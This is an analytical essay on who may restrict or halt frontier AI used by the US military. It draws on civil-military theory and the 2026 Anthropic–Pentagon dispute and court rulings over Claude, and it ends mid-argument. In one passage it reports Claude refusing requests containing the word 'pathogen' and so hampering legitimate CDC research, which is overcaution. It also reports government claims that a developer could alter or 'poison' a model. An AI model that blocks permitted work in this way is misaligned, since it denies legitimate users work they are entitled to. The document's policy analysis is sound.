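# Who can restrict or halt frontier AI once the military depends on it

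## What safety authority over a military system means

Safety authority over a military system is the power to restrict how armed forces use it, or to make them stop, because it may fail or do harm that nobody intended. Armed forces have had to settle who holds that power over aircraft, submarines and nuclear warheads. They now have to settle it for frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. The candidates are the engineers who build and test a system, the officers who fight with it, and the officials who answer to voters for both. In the United States the matter became a public dispute in February 2026, when the AI developer Anthropic refused to lift two limits on what the Pentagon could do with its model Claude. (The Pentagon is the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration has called the Department of War since September 2025.)

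Who should hold authority over a system is a separate question from who can use it. Technical safety authority is the power of people with engineering knowledge of a system to restrict or stop its use on safety grounds. Practical authority is the ability to actually restrict or halt the system, whatever the formal rules. For example, an engineer with a formal right to halt a system may have no means of doing so, while a network administrator without that right may be able to shut it down.

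### How a model gets onto a classified network

A frontier model is a very large set of numbers, called the model weights. In training, a program repeatedly adjusts these numbers until the model predicts its training text well, and further training shapes how it responds to instructions. Anyone with a copy of the weights and suitable computers can run the model. Developers usually surround it with other software, called the safety stack, which includes classifiers that screen requests and answers and can block some of them. Developers don't write the model's behaviour line by line, and no one can reliably predict from the weights what it will do in untested situations. Some faults therefore appear only after people have begun to depend on the model, so the power to restrict it later matters as much as the power to approve it at the start.

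The Pentagon keeps its classified work on networks separate from the public internet. The main network for information up to the Secret level is SIPRNet, the Secret Internet Protocol Router Network. An analyst on SIPRNet cannot open a commercial chatbot's website, so somebody has to install the model on approved machines inside the network. The Pentagon's rules for cloud services at this level, Impact Level 6, require dedicated infrastructure in facilities approved for classified work (STIG Viewer, *Cloud Computing Mission Owner Operating System Security Requirements Guide*, 2024). Microsoft runs one such cloud. According to Microsoft's *Department of Defense (DoD) Impact Level 6 (IL6)*, it connects directly to SIPRNet, and cleared US citizens operate it.

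In April 2025 Microsoft (2025) announced that the Pentagon's network agency had authorised its Azure OpenAI Service, which supplies OpenAI's models, at Impact Level 6. The service was then authorised for every US classification level. Google Cloud won the same approval for its own cloud and for an air-gapped appliance, which runs without a connection to outside networks. The Internet Governance Project, a research group, reports that Claude entered military use through partnerships with the software contractor Palantir, and that Anthropic signed a $200 million Pentagon contract in July 2025. Microsoft did not train OpenAI's models and Palantir did not train Claude, so other firms and agencies can stand between the engineers who know a model best and the officers who use it.

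### Four powers

Saying that an expert "has a say" over a system can mean any of four things. The expert may have a right to be consulted, which obliges the decision-maker to listen but not to follow the advice. The expert may be able to withhold approval that the system needs before it can enter service. The expert may be able to order a stop, which others then have a duty to carry out. Or the expert may be able to make the stop happen, by closing the accounts, disconnecting the power or directing people who will do so.

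Suppose an engineer in a Pentagon test office must sign off on each new version of a model before it goes onto a Secret network. She finds that the latest version mistakes ambulances for military trucks when the imagery is poor, so she refuses to sign, and it stays off the network. Then she discovers the same fault in the old version, which has been in service for a year. She can't stop its use by withholding her signature, because continued use doesn't require one. She can only write to the general in charge of the operation, who has the power to order a stop and is persuaded to do so. A contractor's administrators close the accounts on the main cloud within the hour, but one unit has a copy on an air-gapped appliance in the field, and the order reaches it two days late. During those two days, the sergeant who can switch off the appliance has more practical authority over that copy than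 the engineer or the general.

Even a president's order can take time to stop the military from using an AI system. According to the Internet Governance Project, the Pentagon used Claude in an attack on Iran less than 24 hours after President Trump announced on February 27, 2026, that federal agencies must stop using Anthropic's technology.

Consultation is formally the weakest of these powers, but in practice it can constrain decisions. Peter Feaver and Richard Kohn explain in *Civil-Military Relations in the United States* (2021), an article that the National Defense University reprints for senior officers, that when generals offer a single recommendation as their "best military advice", civilians can hear a threat that critics will use the advice against them if they reject it and it leaks. During President Obama's 2009 review of the war in Afghanistan, military leaders pressed for more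 troops and appealed to allies in Congress and the press. Risa Brooks recounts in *Paradoxes of Professionalism* (2020) that they seemed dismayed when the public saw this as limiting the president's options. An engineer whose warning would embarrass a minister if it became public has some of the same leverage, but secrecy removes most of it.

The power to withhold approval has the opposite weakness. It can block a system before approval but may have no force afterward, as the engineer found. A superior may also be able to grant a waiver, a formal decision to operate without meeting a safety requirement. If a superior can always waive an office's refusals, the office in effect has only a right to be consulted.

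### Three parties

Safety authority needs three parties, though most writing on this subject includes only two, civilians and soldiers. The first is elected leaders and their appointees, such as the president, members of Congress and the secretary of defense. The second is operational command, the officers and officials who direct forces and answer for completing missions. The third is technical experts, who know from design work and testing how a system behaves and how it fails. These experts may be service members, civil servants or company employees.

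Civilian control means the subordination of the armed forces to elected leaders and their appointees. Feaver and Kohn trace that authority to the electorate, which chooses civilian politicians and can dismiss them, rather than to superior wisdom. An unelected engineer at a software firm is a civilian in the everyday sense, but that gives the engineer no share in civilian control.

Civilian control can work as intended even when officials overrule technical experts. Suppose engineers warn the secretary of defense about a model, and the secretary understands the warning but tells commanders to keep using the model. If the commanders obey, civilian control has worked, whether or not the decision was wise. If the engineers instead had a switch that the secretary could not override, technical safety authority would be much stronger, but civilian control would be incomplete. A commander who quietly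 ignores a restriction that the secretary imposed on a model at the engineers' recommendation defeats both.

Elected leaders can also be divided. Congress may pass a law giving a technical office the power to withhold approval, and an appointee who then ignores the office is defying elected leaders while claiming to speak for them. The National Defense University asks its senior officers to consider and say what they would do when branches of government hold conflicting authority over the military.

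Civilians may also give way without anyone overruling them. *Principals with Agency* (2022), a study of civilian deference to the military, separates leaders who defer for political benefit from those who defer out of ignorance or lack of power. Ignorance is more worrying for civilian control because it leaves civilians in the weaker position whatever their formal rank. With AI, an appointee may depend on the commander to explain what the operation requires and on the engineer to explain what the model does, without being able to check either explanation.

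### Huntington's division of labour

The political scientist Samuel Huntington gave the classic account of the relationship between civilian leaders and the military in *The Soldier and the State* (1957). He wanted armed forces that could win wars and would still obey, and proposed "objective civilian control." As Brooks describes it, civilian leaders decide when and for what purpose to use force, while officers plan and conduct operations and keep out of politics. Civilians grant officers this autonomy, and in return a professional officer corps "stands ready to carry out the wishes of any civilian group" with legitimate authority, in Huntington's words as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Democracy at Arms*.

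Huntington's theory of civil-military relations has no obvious place for the safety engineer. The expertise he had in mind was the officer's "management of violence", which is a different skill from knowing how often a model misreads a blurred image. It is also unclear whether the model belongs to the officers' domain or the civilians'. In Feaver and Kohn's summary of the theory, officers decide matters of weapons, operations and tactics, but civilians decide which weapons to buy. A contract term that limits what a model may do is both part of a purchase and a rule for operations.

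This difficulty is part of a wider complaint about Huntington's scheme, which depends on a clear line between political and military matters. Brooks argues that many conflicts offer no such line. Feaver (2015), in *The Irony of American Civil-Military Relations*, adds that new military technologies "make hash out of old civil-military distinctions" and that civilian leaders themselves decide, case by case, where the line runs. *Agency Theory*, a paper on civil-military relations in Africa, notes that Huntington's argument may also be circular, since he explains control by professionalism and defines professionalism as willing submission to control. The promise of autonomy partly answers this objection, because it gives officers a reason to submit. The historical record also counts against Huntington. The Ashbrook Center's *Civilian Rumsfeld*, drawing on Feaver's later work, reports that by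 many of Huntington's own indicators American civilians never adopted objective control during the Cold War, and the United States prevailed anyway.

The theory still matters because officers believe it. Brooks quotes a former commandant of the Army War College as saying that soldiers learn Huntington's separate spheres from their days as junior lieutenants. An officer with that training will tend to see a restriction on a model in the middle of a campaign as an outsider's attempt to take control.

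### Always and never

Feaver's *Guarding the Guardians* (1992) examines the control of nuclear weapons, the hardest case for any division of labour. A state wants these weapons always to work when the proper authority orders their use, and never to go off by accident or without that order. Measures that serve one aim tend to undermine the other. A president who authorises field commanders in advance to fire under attack makes retaliation more certain, since an enemy can no longer prevent it by killing the president, but also gives more people the chance to fire wrongly. Extra layers of authorisation reduce that risk but slow the response when an attack may be destroying the weapons.

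Feaver described two extremes of control over weapons. Under assertive control, political leaders keep both the decision to use the weapons and physical control of them. Under delegative control, lower-level commanders hold the weapons and are able to use them. No state can keep fully assertive control all the way through a launch, because a crew has to carry it out. States differ in whether they hand over control in peacetime, early in a crisis, or late in one.

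A military AI model raises a similar conflict. A commander wants it to work whenever the mission calls for it, and a safety engineer wants it never to do certain things. A block added for safety will sometimes stop the model from doing what the commander needs. The Internet Governance Project gives a civilian example in which Anthropic, concerned about biological weapons, made Claude refuse requests containing the word "pathogen", which hampered the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in its legitimate study of pathogens. The group adds that the Pentagon is legitimately concerned that a built-in restriction might stop Claude from doing something the military needs.

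The comparison with nuclear weapons is imperfect, and the difference makes the engineer's job harder. Nuclear forces spend nearly all their time waiting, so their owners can accept locks and procedures that take a few minutes. Staff may put questions to a model all day, and every needless refusal annoys someone with a deadline. The disaster the restriction is meant to prevent may be years away or may never come, so the engineer gets daily complaints about "always" and little evidence about "never".

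### Why an agent complies

In *Armed Servants* (2003), Feaver turned from nuclear weapons to obedience in general. The book borrows from economics the idea of a principal, who wants something done, and an agent, who does it, knows more about it and wants somewhat different things. *Agency Theory* illustrates the problem with a car owner and a mechanic. The owner cannot tell which repairs are necessary, and the mechanic earns more from expensive ones. Civilians are in a similar position to the car owner, because the military both advises on operations and carries them out, and can exaggerate the cost of one it dislikes. Feaver calls doing what civilians want "working" and failing to do it "shirking". By this definition, even a diligent officer is shirking if he pursues a goal that civilians did not choose.

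This rests on a claim about democracy. Feaver holds that civilians "have the right to be wrong". Experts may know better, but the decision still belongs to the people's representatives, who also decide beforehand which matters to leave to the military.

Whether officers work or shirk depends, in Feaver's account, on whether they expect civilians to find out and, if so, to punish them. In its simplest form the condition for compliance is:

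**chance of detection × penalty > gain from not complying**

Suppose a unit is under orders to have a person check every target that a model proposes. Its commander values the time saved by skipping the check at 10 and puts the harm from being penalized at 40. The commander then has an incentive to comply only if the chance of detection is above 10 ÷ 40, or 25 percent. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones.

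If 40 percent of violations in an open programme would come to light, the expected penalty is 0.40 × 40 = 16, which exceeds the gain of 10, so the commander complies. Once the programme is classified, Feaver's "fire alarms", outsiders such as journalists and think tanks who watch the military for their own reasons, can no longer see it. The "police patrols", audits and inspections that civilians order, need cleared staff and cost more, and the Ashbrook Center notes that costlier monitoring is likely to be less intrusive. If detection falls to 10 percent, the expected penalty is 4 and the commander skips the check. To restore compliance by changing only the penalty, civilians would have to raise it above 100.

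Even a classified system could make violations easier to find than they were with paper maps and radio, if it logs every query. *Civilian monitoring of U.S. military operations in the information age* (Coletta and Feaver, 2006) argues that new technology gives civilians more power to monitor operations, and that tacit bargaining should become more common as commanders see their autonomy shrink. But logs help only if someone outside the chain of command has clearance to read them and actually does so.

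Feaver also dropped the assumption, common in economics, that detection automatically leads to punishment. If civilians punish only half the violations they find, the expected penalty in the open programme drops from 16 to 8, and the commander stops complying even though detection has not changed. If the chance of punishment falls below one in four, even perfect monitoring would not secure compliance. Bessner and Lorber (2012), in *Toward a Theory of Civil–Military Punishment*, study two cases in which they see little doubt that insubordination occurred. President Truman dismissed General Douglas MacArthur during the Korean War, but General Colin Powell kept his post although he helped to defeat President Clinton's plan to let gay people serve openly. War can also increase what a commander gains by skipping the check. If that gain rises to 30 under fire, compliance needs a detection chance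 above 75 percent even if every detected violation is punished.

Feaver's model describes civilians and soldiers in countries where the military accepts that civilians may punish it, so applying it to safety reviewers extends it beyond its original subject. A reviewer who monitors a commander on the civilians' behalf fits easily, as another way for civilians to detect shirking. A reviewer who can withhold approval is also an agent, and one who blocks a system that elected leaders have lawfully decided to use is shirking in Feaver's sense, even if the engineering reasons are sound. Feaver accepted that result for soldiers, writing that the republic would be better served "even by foolish working than by enlightened shirking". The model fits a company less well. Officers who shirk face forced retirement or a court martial, while a company faces the loss of a contract. A company can also turn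 down the contract in the first place, which a soldier cannot do with a lawful order.

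## The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic used that freedom in February 2026, when it refused the Pentagon's terms for continuing to use Claude. The Pentagon excluded the company as a security risk, and Anthropic sued in two courts. A federal judge in California ruled for the company in August, and an appeals court in Washington ruled for the government in September. The courts reviewed different orders under different statutes, so neither ruling cancels the other.

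### Two limits in a contract

The Pentagon began using Claude in military operations in 2024, according to a court order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Most of the later chronology comes from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which relies largely on undisputed facts. National security agencies had their own version of the model, Claude Gov, from March 2025. The Pentagon's security agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months before giving it a Top Secret facility clearance. Anthropic's July 2025 contract with the Pentagon's AI office had a two-year term and a $200 million ceiling.

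Claude Gov came with a usage policy, contract terms listing the uses of its model that a developer prohibits. The Pentagon's version was looser than the one for ordinary customers, and by January 2026 it allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. It never allowed mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, in which the model would select a target and launch a strike by itself. Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do and had no technical means of enforcing the policy.

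In autumn 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing a new deployment on the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept an "any lawful use" term, which would let the department and its contractors use Claude for any legal purpose. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two. From December 4, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued about this by email with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, while they exchanged draft contract terms.

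Amodei defended the weapons limit on engineering grounds. Training and testing Claude had persuaded Anthropic that the model could not yet do this work reliably enough, given the harm a mistake would do. The case for the surveillance limit was only partly technical. Claude might gather more information about Americans than its user intended, but Anthropic also believed that AI makes surveillance possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address". This second argument is about the adequacy of the law, which engineers have no special standing to settle.

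Amodei told Michael in January that the proposals were based on knowledge of the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", and repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon remove Claude if it wanted another supplier. But Anthropic also said that dropping the limits would "contradict our deeply held values". Officials could therefore read its refusal to drop them as a safety warning or as a political stand.

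The dispute hardened in January. On January 3, US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a news report on the later appeals ruling, cites media accounts in the court record that Anthropic raised concerns with Palantir about Claude's role in the operation. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding, and Amodei assured the Pentagon that the company had no objection. On January 9, as part of a wider AI strategy, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every Pentagon contract for AI services. After that, Michael could hardly concede the two limits without going against Hegseth's order.

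### The ultimatum and the orders

Amodei met Hegseth on February 24. Anthropic's head of policy, Sarah Heck, described the meeting in a declaration that the government did not dispute. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that the Pentagon had other suppliers who would never hold a veto over it. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a formal finding that excludes a supplier from sensitive government systems on security grounds. Alternatively, he might invoke the Defense Production Act, declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to provide Claude without the limits. This second threat was hard to reconcile with the first, which assumed that Claude was too risky to keep.

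Amodei refused in a public statement on February 26. He accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, but wrote that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the Pentagon wanted. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. A little over an hour later Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". He directed the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk and barred every military contractor from "any commercial activity" with the company, including work unrelated to defence. He said Anthropic would keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months.

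On March 3, Hegseth formalized the designation under two statutes. The Pentagon's chief information officer then gave the department's components 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

### The Michael memorandum

The government's reasons come almost entirely from a four-page memorandum that Michael wrote on March 2, one business day after Hegseth announced the outcome. Pentagon regulations assign this kind of risk assessment to the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael later explained that reorganisations in 2025 had moved assessments of AI suppliers to his office. He was still negotiating with Anthropic while he assessed it.

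Michael argued on technical grounds that the Pentagon would be operating "a black box controlled by a hostile party". He said Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of an operation if it thought someone had crossed one of its red lines, and that the model might "drift" as the company introduced new data. The rest of the memorandum concerned Anthropic's conduct. Michael wrote that the risk rose when the company insisted on terms stricter than the law, rose again when it asked for "an approval role in the operational decision chain", and became unacceptable after it took the dispute to the press and its leadership questioned a military use of Claude.

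During the litigation, the government dropped its claim that Anthropic could disable Claude mid-operation. Michael made the claim in a court declaration on March 17 but left it out of his next one, a week later. Anthropic submitted evidence that it cannot access a model once it is running on the Pentagon's systems, and the government offered no rebuttal. Government lawyers instead argued that Anthropic might deliver a "poisoned" new version.

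The allegation about an approval role has more substance. Michael traced it to a December 4 meeting where, he said, Anthropic's leaders expected the Pentagon to call them in real time for permission to make an exception to one of the limits. The California judge took this as an offer of flexibility, which it was, because the contract otherwise allowed no exceptions. But a commander who has to call a supplier during an operation depends on the supplier's consent. An officer trained in Huntington's idea of separate spheres could fairly call that a veto, at least over the two prohibited uses.

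Michael's behaviour weakens his account of the danger. On March 2 he described Anthropic as an unacceptable threat to national security. On March 4, the day after the designation, he emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### Two statutes and two courts

Congress has passed two laws that let the Pentagon exclude technology suppliers that pose a risk. The laws overlap but differ in whose conduct they cover, what a supplier may do before it is excluded, and where it can sue.

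| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | A 2011 defence authorisation act, for the Pentagon | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, for federal agencies generally |
| Who poses the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they may do | Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
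| Main procedural check | Notice to congressional committees, with a discussion of less intrusive measures | Notice to the supplier and a chance to respond, which the agency may delay in an emergency |
| Where the supplier sues | A federal trial court | Only the D.C. Circuit, within 60 days |
| Result for Anthropic | Designation set aside, August 27, 2026 | Designation upheld, September 25, 2026 |

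Under either law, the secretary must find in writing that excluding a supplier is necessary to protect national security and that "less intrusive measures" are not reasonably available. Section 4713 also lets an agency bar its contractors from hiring the supplier as a subcontractor on the agency's work, so the Pentagon can keep Claude out of systems that other companies build for the military.

The last difference is why Anthropic brought two cases. The US Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit normally hears appeals, but Congress gave it sole power to review exclusions under section 4713. *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026) reports that Anthropic petitioned that court on March 9. Anthropic also sued in California that day over the section 3252 designation, the president's order and Hegseth's ban on contractors' dealings with the company.

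On March 26 the California judge suspended the measures before her court but made clear that nobody had to buy Claude. On April 8 the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the other designation but agreed to hear the case quickly. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the appeals judges weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against "judicial management" of how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war.

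### The California judgment

On August 27 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California gave Anthropic summary judgment on most of its claims. A judge can grant summary judgment without a trial when the facts that matter are not in dispute.

The ruling on the statute depended on what it means to "sabotage" or "subvert" a system. The judge read these words as aimed at "covert acts or hacks, not overt, public positions regarding contract terms", and Anthropic had spent months telling the Pentagon which uses it would not permit. When Congress wrote the law, it was worried about counterfeit parts and malicious code. The Pentagon's 2012 instructions described the threat as foreign intelligence services, terrorists and "other hostile elements". The judge accepted that a software supplier could slip an unwanted function into an update, but many defence suppliers could do the same,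 and Anthropic differed from them only in having asked questions and argued its case in public.

The judge also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its speech. Government lawyers argued that the Pentagon would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had kept its refusal private. The judge disagreed because the two limits had been in the contract all along, while the Pentagon gave Anthropic security clearances and praised Claude, and nobody recorded a supply-chain concern until the dispute became public. The president and Hegseth then attacked the company's politics and "arrogance" when they announced their measures.

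Hegseth's ultimatum is the government's best evidence on this point. On February 24 he told Anthropic it could avoid designation by signing, and he did not require the company to keep quiet. This suggests that its refusal to sign triggered the designation. But the government's lawyers had argued in their briefs that Anthropic might secretly alter Claude whatever rights the contract gave the Pentagon, and the judge took this as a concession that signing would not have prevented the designation.

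The remaining findings concerned procedure. Anthropic had received no notice of the case against it and no chance to reply, though it could easily have corrected the Pentagon's mistake about remote access. Hegseth had said that no less intrusive measures were available, but the record contained no evidence that anyone had considered them, and his letters to Congress did not discuss them. The wrong under secretary had written the risk assessment. The government conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to bar contractors from doing any business with Anthropic.

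Anthropic lost on some points. The judge rejected its argument that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she ruled for several agencies that had taken no final action against the company. She also repeated that the Pentagon may choose whichever AI supplier it likes.

### The D.C. Circuit's decision

The appeals court heard argument on May 19. According to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, Judge Gregory Katsas worried that Claude might not work as the government wanted, and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box". On September 25 Katsas and Rao ruled for the Pentagon, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

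Katsas's opinion for the D.C. Circuit in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) starts from Anthropic's own description of Claude. The company trains Claude to refuse some tasks, such as making biological weapons, and to follow a written "constitution" of values. Katsas wrote that such restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. The argument over the overseas operation then left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude "would perform as needed and intended". The majority considered this ample support for finding a risk under the 2018 law.

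A broad legal reading of "manipulate" made this possible. According to Bot Mutiny, the majority held that a supplier poses a covered risk if it might shape how a product is built or run in a way that withholds a function from the user. The supplier need not have a bad motive, because the definition, the judges wrote, "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." They did not doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions".

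Anthropic had answered that it has no kill switch. The majority focused more on the next version of Claude than on the installed one. It reasoned that Anthropic shapes each new version in training, and that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". This argument is stronger than Michael's original one, because a military that wants to keep up must keep taking new versions, and the developer can decide each time what the model will refuse.

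The factual support for the argument is weaker. The restrictions Anthropic trains into Claude differ from the two contractual limits, and the California record contains no case of Claude enforcing either limit by itself. The problem at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention involved the ordinary commercial model, not Claude Gov, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix it. The Pentagon and its cloud providers also test each new version before they allow its use. The California judge gave that testing considerable weight because the government had produced no evidence that the tests would miss a hidden change. The majority can still reply that a supplier's future choices are uncertain and that Congress left the Pentagon to judge how much uncertainty to accept.

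On less intrusive measures, the majority accepted that Hegseth could prefer "a clean break" to a slow inquiry into every contractor's use of Claude. It also held that any error in notice had become harmless, because the Pentagon had sent Anthropic its supporting materials on March 19, Anthropic had responded, and Hegseth had refused on June 3 to change his mind. The California judge had declined to excuse the procedural failures under section 3252, partly because she could not rule out that fuller information beforehand would have changed the decision. A supplier may reasonably doubt that its objections count for as much after the secretary has announced the decision and called it final.

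The two courts disagree about the statutes less than their outcomes suggest. According to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026), the Pentagon told the D.C. Circuit in early September that the designations were "distinct agency actions". The majority agreed, and said it had "no quarrel" with the California court's conclusions under the narrower definition in section 3252. The same conduct can therefore make a company a supply-chain risk under one definition but not the other.

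The two courts do disagree on free speech. The D.C. Circuit found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic because it refused "a contract term that the Department deemed essential", not because it campaigned for AI regulation. The California judge was directly reviewing the president's and Hegseth's public attacks, which were challenged as orders, and this may explain part of the difference. But both courts were assessing the motives of the same officials over the same few days.

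### The dissent and the petition for rehearing

Henderson thought the majority had misread "manipulate", the word on which its decision depended. In the passages that Bot Mutiny quotes and summarises, she argued that the word takes its meaning from its neighbours in the list, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function". On her reading, it covers only intentionally subversive and deceptive acts, not a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse summarises her as arguing that Anthropic did fall within the definition, which was the majority's position on the main question, but her quoted words show the opposite.

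The text partly supports each side. Congress replaced "an adversary" with "any person" in the later law and attached "maliciously" to only one of the verbs, which suggests that a person can manipulate a product without malice. On the other hand, every developer decides how its product will behave. If such a decision counts as manipulation whenever it stops the product from doing something a customer wants, the word covers everything else on the list, and Congress had no reason to mention sabotage. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, adds that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, while Congress's own statements about the law point to different threats.

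Henderson also wrote that whichever company replaces Anthropic would face a choice: "Agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a ...". CCIA, a technology trade group that had supported Anthropic in court, warns in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the decision leaves contractors unsure what now counts as a supply-chain risk.

On October 13 Anthropic asked the three judges to reconsider or, failing that, for the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argued that the majority gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility or bad motive. It also cited the conflict with the California ruling and objected that Hegseth had skipped the advance notice Congress required. Full-court rehearings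 are rare, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks this one is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The petition was still pending on November 20, the latest date for which its status is known, so the September decision remained in force going into December.

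### What a supplier can refuse

A supplier can refuse the Pentagon's terms. Neither court ordered Anthropic to provide Claude on those terms, and both left the Pentagon free to buy from someone else. Hegseth excluded Anthropic rather than invoke the Defense Production Act, so the courts have not decided whether the government could use that law to make a developer lift its safety limits.

Under the D.C. Circuit's decision, however, the Pentagon can bar a supplier that refuses its terms from other contracts and from work as a subcontractor, even if the supplier stated its limits openly and meant no harm. The California judgment removes the heaviest additional penalties, which were the government-wide ban and the order that contractors cut all ties with Anthropic. Anthropic had estimated that the full set of measures would cost it billions of dollars in 2026. Even the remaining penalties might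 put a company that depended on military customers out of business, so it would have good reason to agree to the Pentagon's terms.

Refusal also does little to restrict what the military does with AI. Anthropic could withhold its own approval, but the Pentagon could get approval from another developer. The refusal did not halt the copies of Claude already in service, which Hegseth expected the Pentagon to keep using for up to six months. The two limits bound the Pentagon only while it was willing to accept them in a contract.

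The rulings leave it unclear whether a supplier would fare better by refusing quietly and on purely technical grounds. The California judge protected Anthropic partly because it had spoken on a matter of public concern, and a supplier that refused silently would have a weaker claim to that protection. The D.C. Circuit's test does not depend on the supplier's reasons. If a developer found that its model misidentified targets and trained the next version to decline targeting requests, the Pentagon could, on the majority's reading, treat that change as manipulation that denies it a function, even if the engineering was sound. The full D.C. Circuit could remove this difficulty by adopting Henderson's reading. The government could also try to overturn the California judgment in the Ninth Circuit, where its appeal against the March injunction had been on hold until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

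In both cases, the judges had to decide whether officials had used their powers lawfully. They could do that without ruling on Amodei's claim that Claude is too unreliable for autonomous weapons. Hegseth had called that concern understandable, and the Pentagon did not defend the designation by showing that Claude could be used safely in such weapons.

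## The case for leaving the decision to elected officials and commanders

The Pentagon's objection to Anthropic's two limits was mainly about who decides. When Hegseth announced the designation, he wrote that the president and the American people would determine the destiny of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". In an April statement carried by Fox News (2026), Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche said control of military operations belongs to the president and the Pentagon, "not a tech company". The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank founded by former Trump officials, filed a brief for the government in the D.C. Circuit. In *AFPI files amicus brief supporting government authority in Anthropic case*, its chief legal officer, O'Neill (2026), said control of operations can't rest with "a private permission structure".

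This view leaves companies some freedom. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argues that it can't expect to become embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations". The view also allows government engineers to advise, and even to hold back a model, as long as officials can overrule them.

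The main defenders of this position have been officials and advocates rather than scholars of civil-military relations, although Feaver's principle that civilians have a right to be wrong gives it a scholarly basis. AFPI filed the only outside brief supporting the government. Former service secretaries and retired senior officers filed in support of Anthropic, according to the D.C. Circuit. They opposed the designation, but a person can oppose it and still think companies should have no veto.

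### Voters can remove officials but not executives

The argument from accountability has three premises:

1. The people who decide how a democracy uses force should answer to its voters.
2. Voters can remove a president, and the president's appointees with him, but they can't remove a company's executives.
3. A supplier that can forbid a lawful use of its model is helping to decide how the country uses force.

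Therefore, a supplier should not have that power.

In DefenseScoop's *Pentagon CTO urges Anthropic to 'cross the Rubicon'*, Michael argued that Congress writes bills, the president signs them and agencies write the regulations, so a company that adds its own policies is acting outside that process, which he called "not democratic." In The Washington Times (2026), Nathan Leamer, who runs the advocacy group Build American AI, compared Anthropic with Ford, which built thousands of B-24 bombers during the Second World War without asking to review target lists. Wildeford, who thinks the Pentagon behaved badly, still calls the principle "entirely defensible" in *The Pentagon's War on Anthropic* and warns that giving every contractor a moral veto would produce a patchwork of private restrictions.

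The comparison with Ford works better for Anthropic's limit on surveillance than for its limit on autonomous weapons. An aircraft maker doesn't choose targets, but it does tell the air force how much weight the wings will bear, and nobody calls that a veto. The weapons limit was partly a warning of this kind, while the surveillance limit was more of a political judgement, the kind Leamer wants to leave to elected leaders. But even the weapons limit went further than a warning, because an air force can overload a wing at its own risk, whereas Anthropic's contract prohibited the use.

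A harder problem is that an accountable official may not understand why a model fails. Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told DefenseScoop that the technology "fails in unpredictable ways", and said she hoped Anthropic had been asking about military uses to help make them safe. If a strike kills the wrong people, the official who approved the model may not be able to tell whether the model, the imagery or the operator caused the error. Voters may never learn that a model was involved if the operation is secret.

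Defenders can reply that no secretary of defense could design a submarine reactor either. The secretary hires people who can, and answers for the choice. The D.C. Circuit similarly held that balancing the risks of new technology was part of Hegseth's job. This is a good reason to give officials the final decision. But the argument depends on officials hearing from people who understand the system, and many of the people who understand a frontier model work for the company that trained it. A secretary who treats their warnings as an attempt to seize power is likely to hear fewer of them.

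The argument also does not cover voters outside the United States. Anthropic's models reach the British Ministry of Defence mainly through Palantir, according to the University of Oxford (2026). British voters cannot remove Hegseth or Amodei, so their say over the model's use depends on whether their own ministers can restrict it.

### A commander has to know that the tool will work

The second argument is about military operations and would apply even in a country without elections:

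1. Commanders must know before an operation whether their tools will work during it.
2. A supplier with a right to object may do so after the operation has begun.
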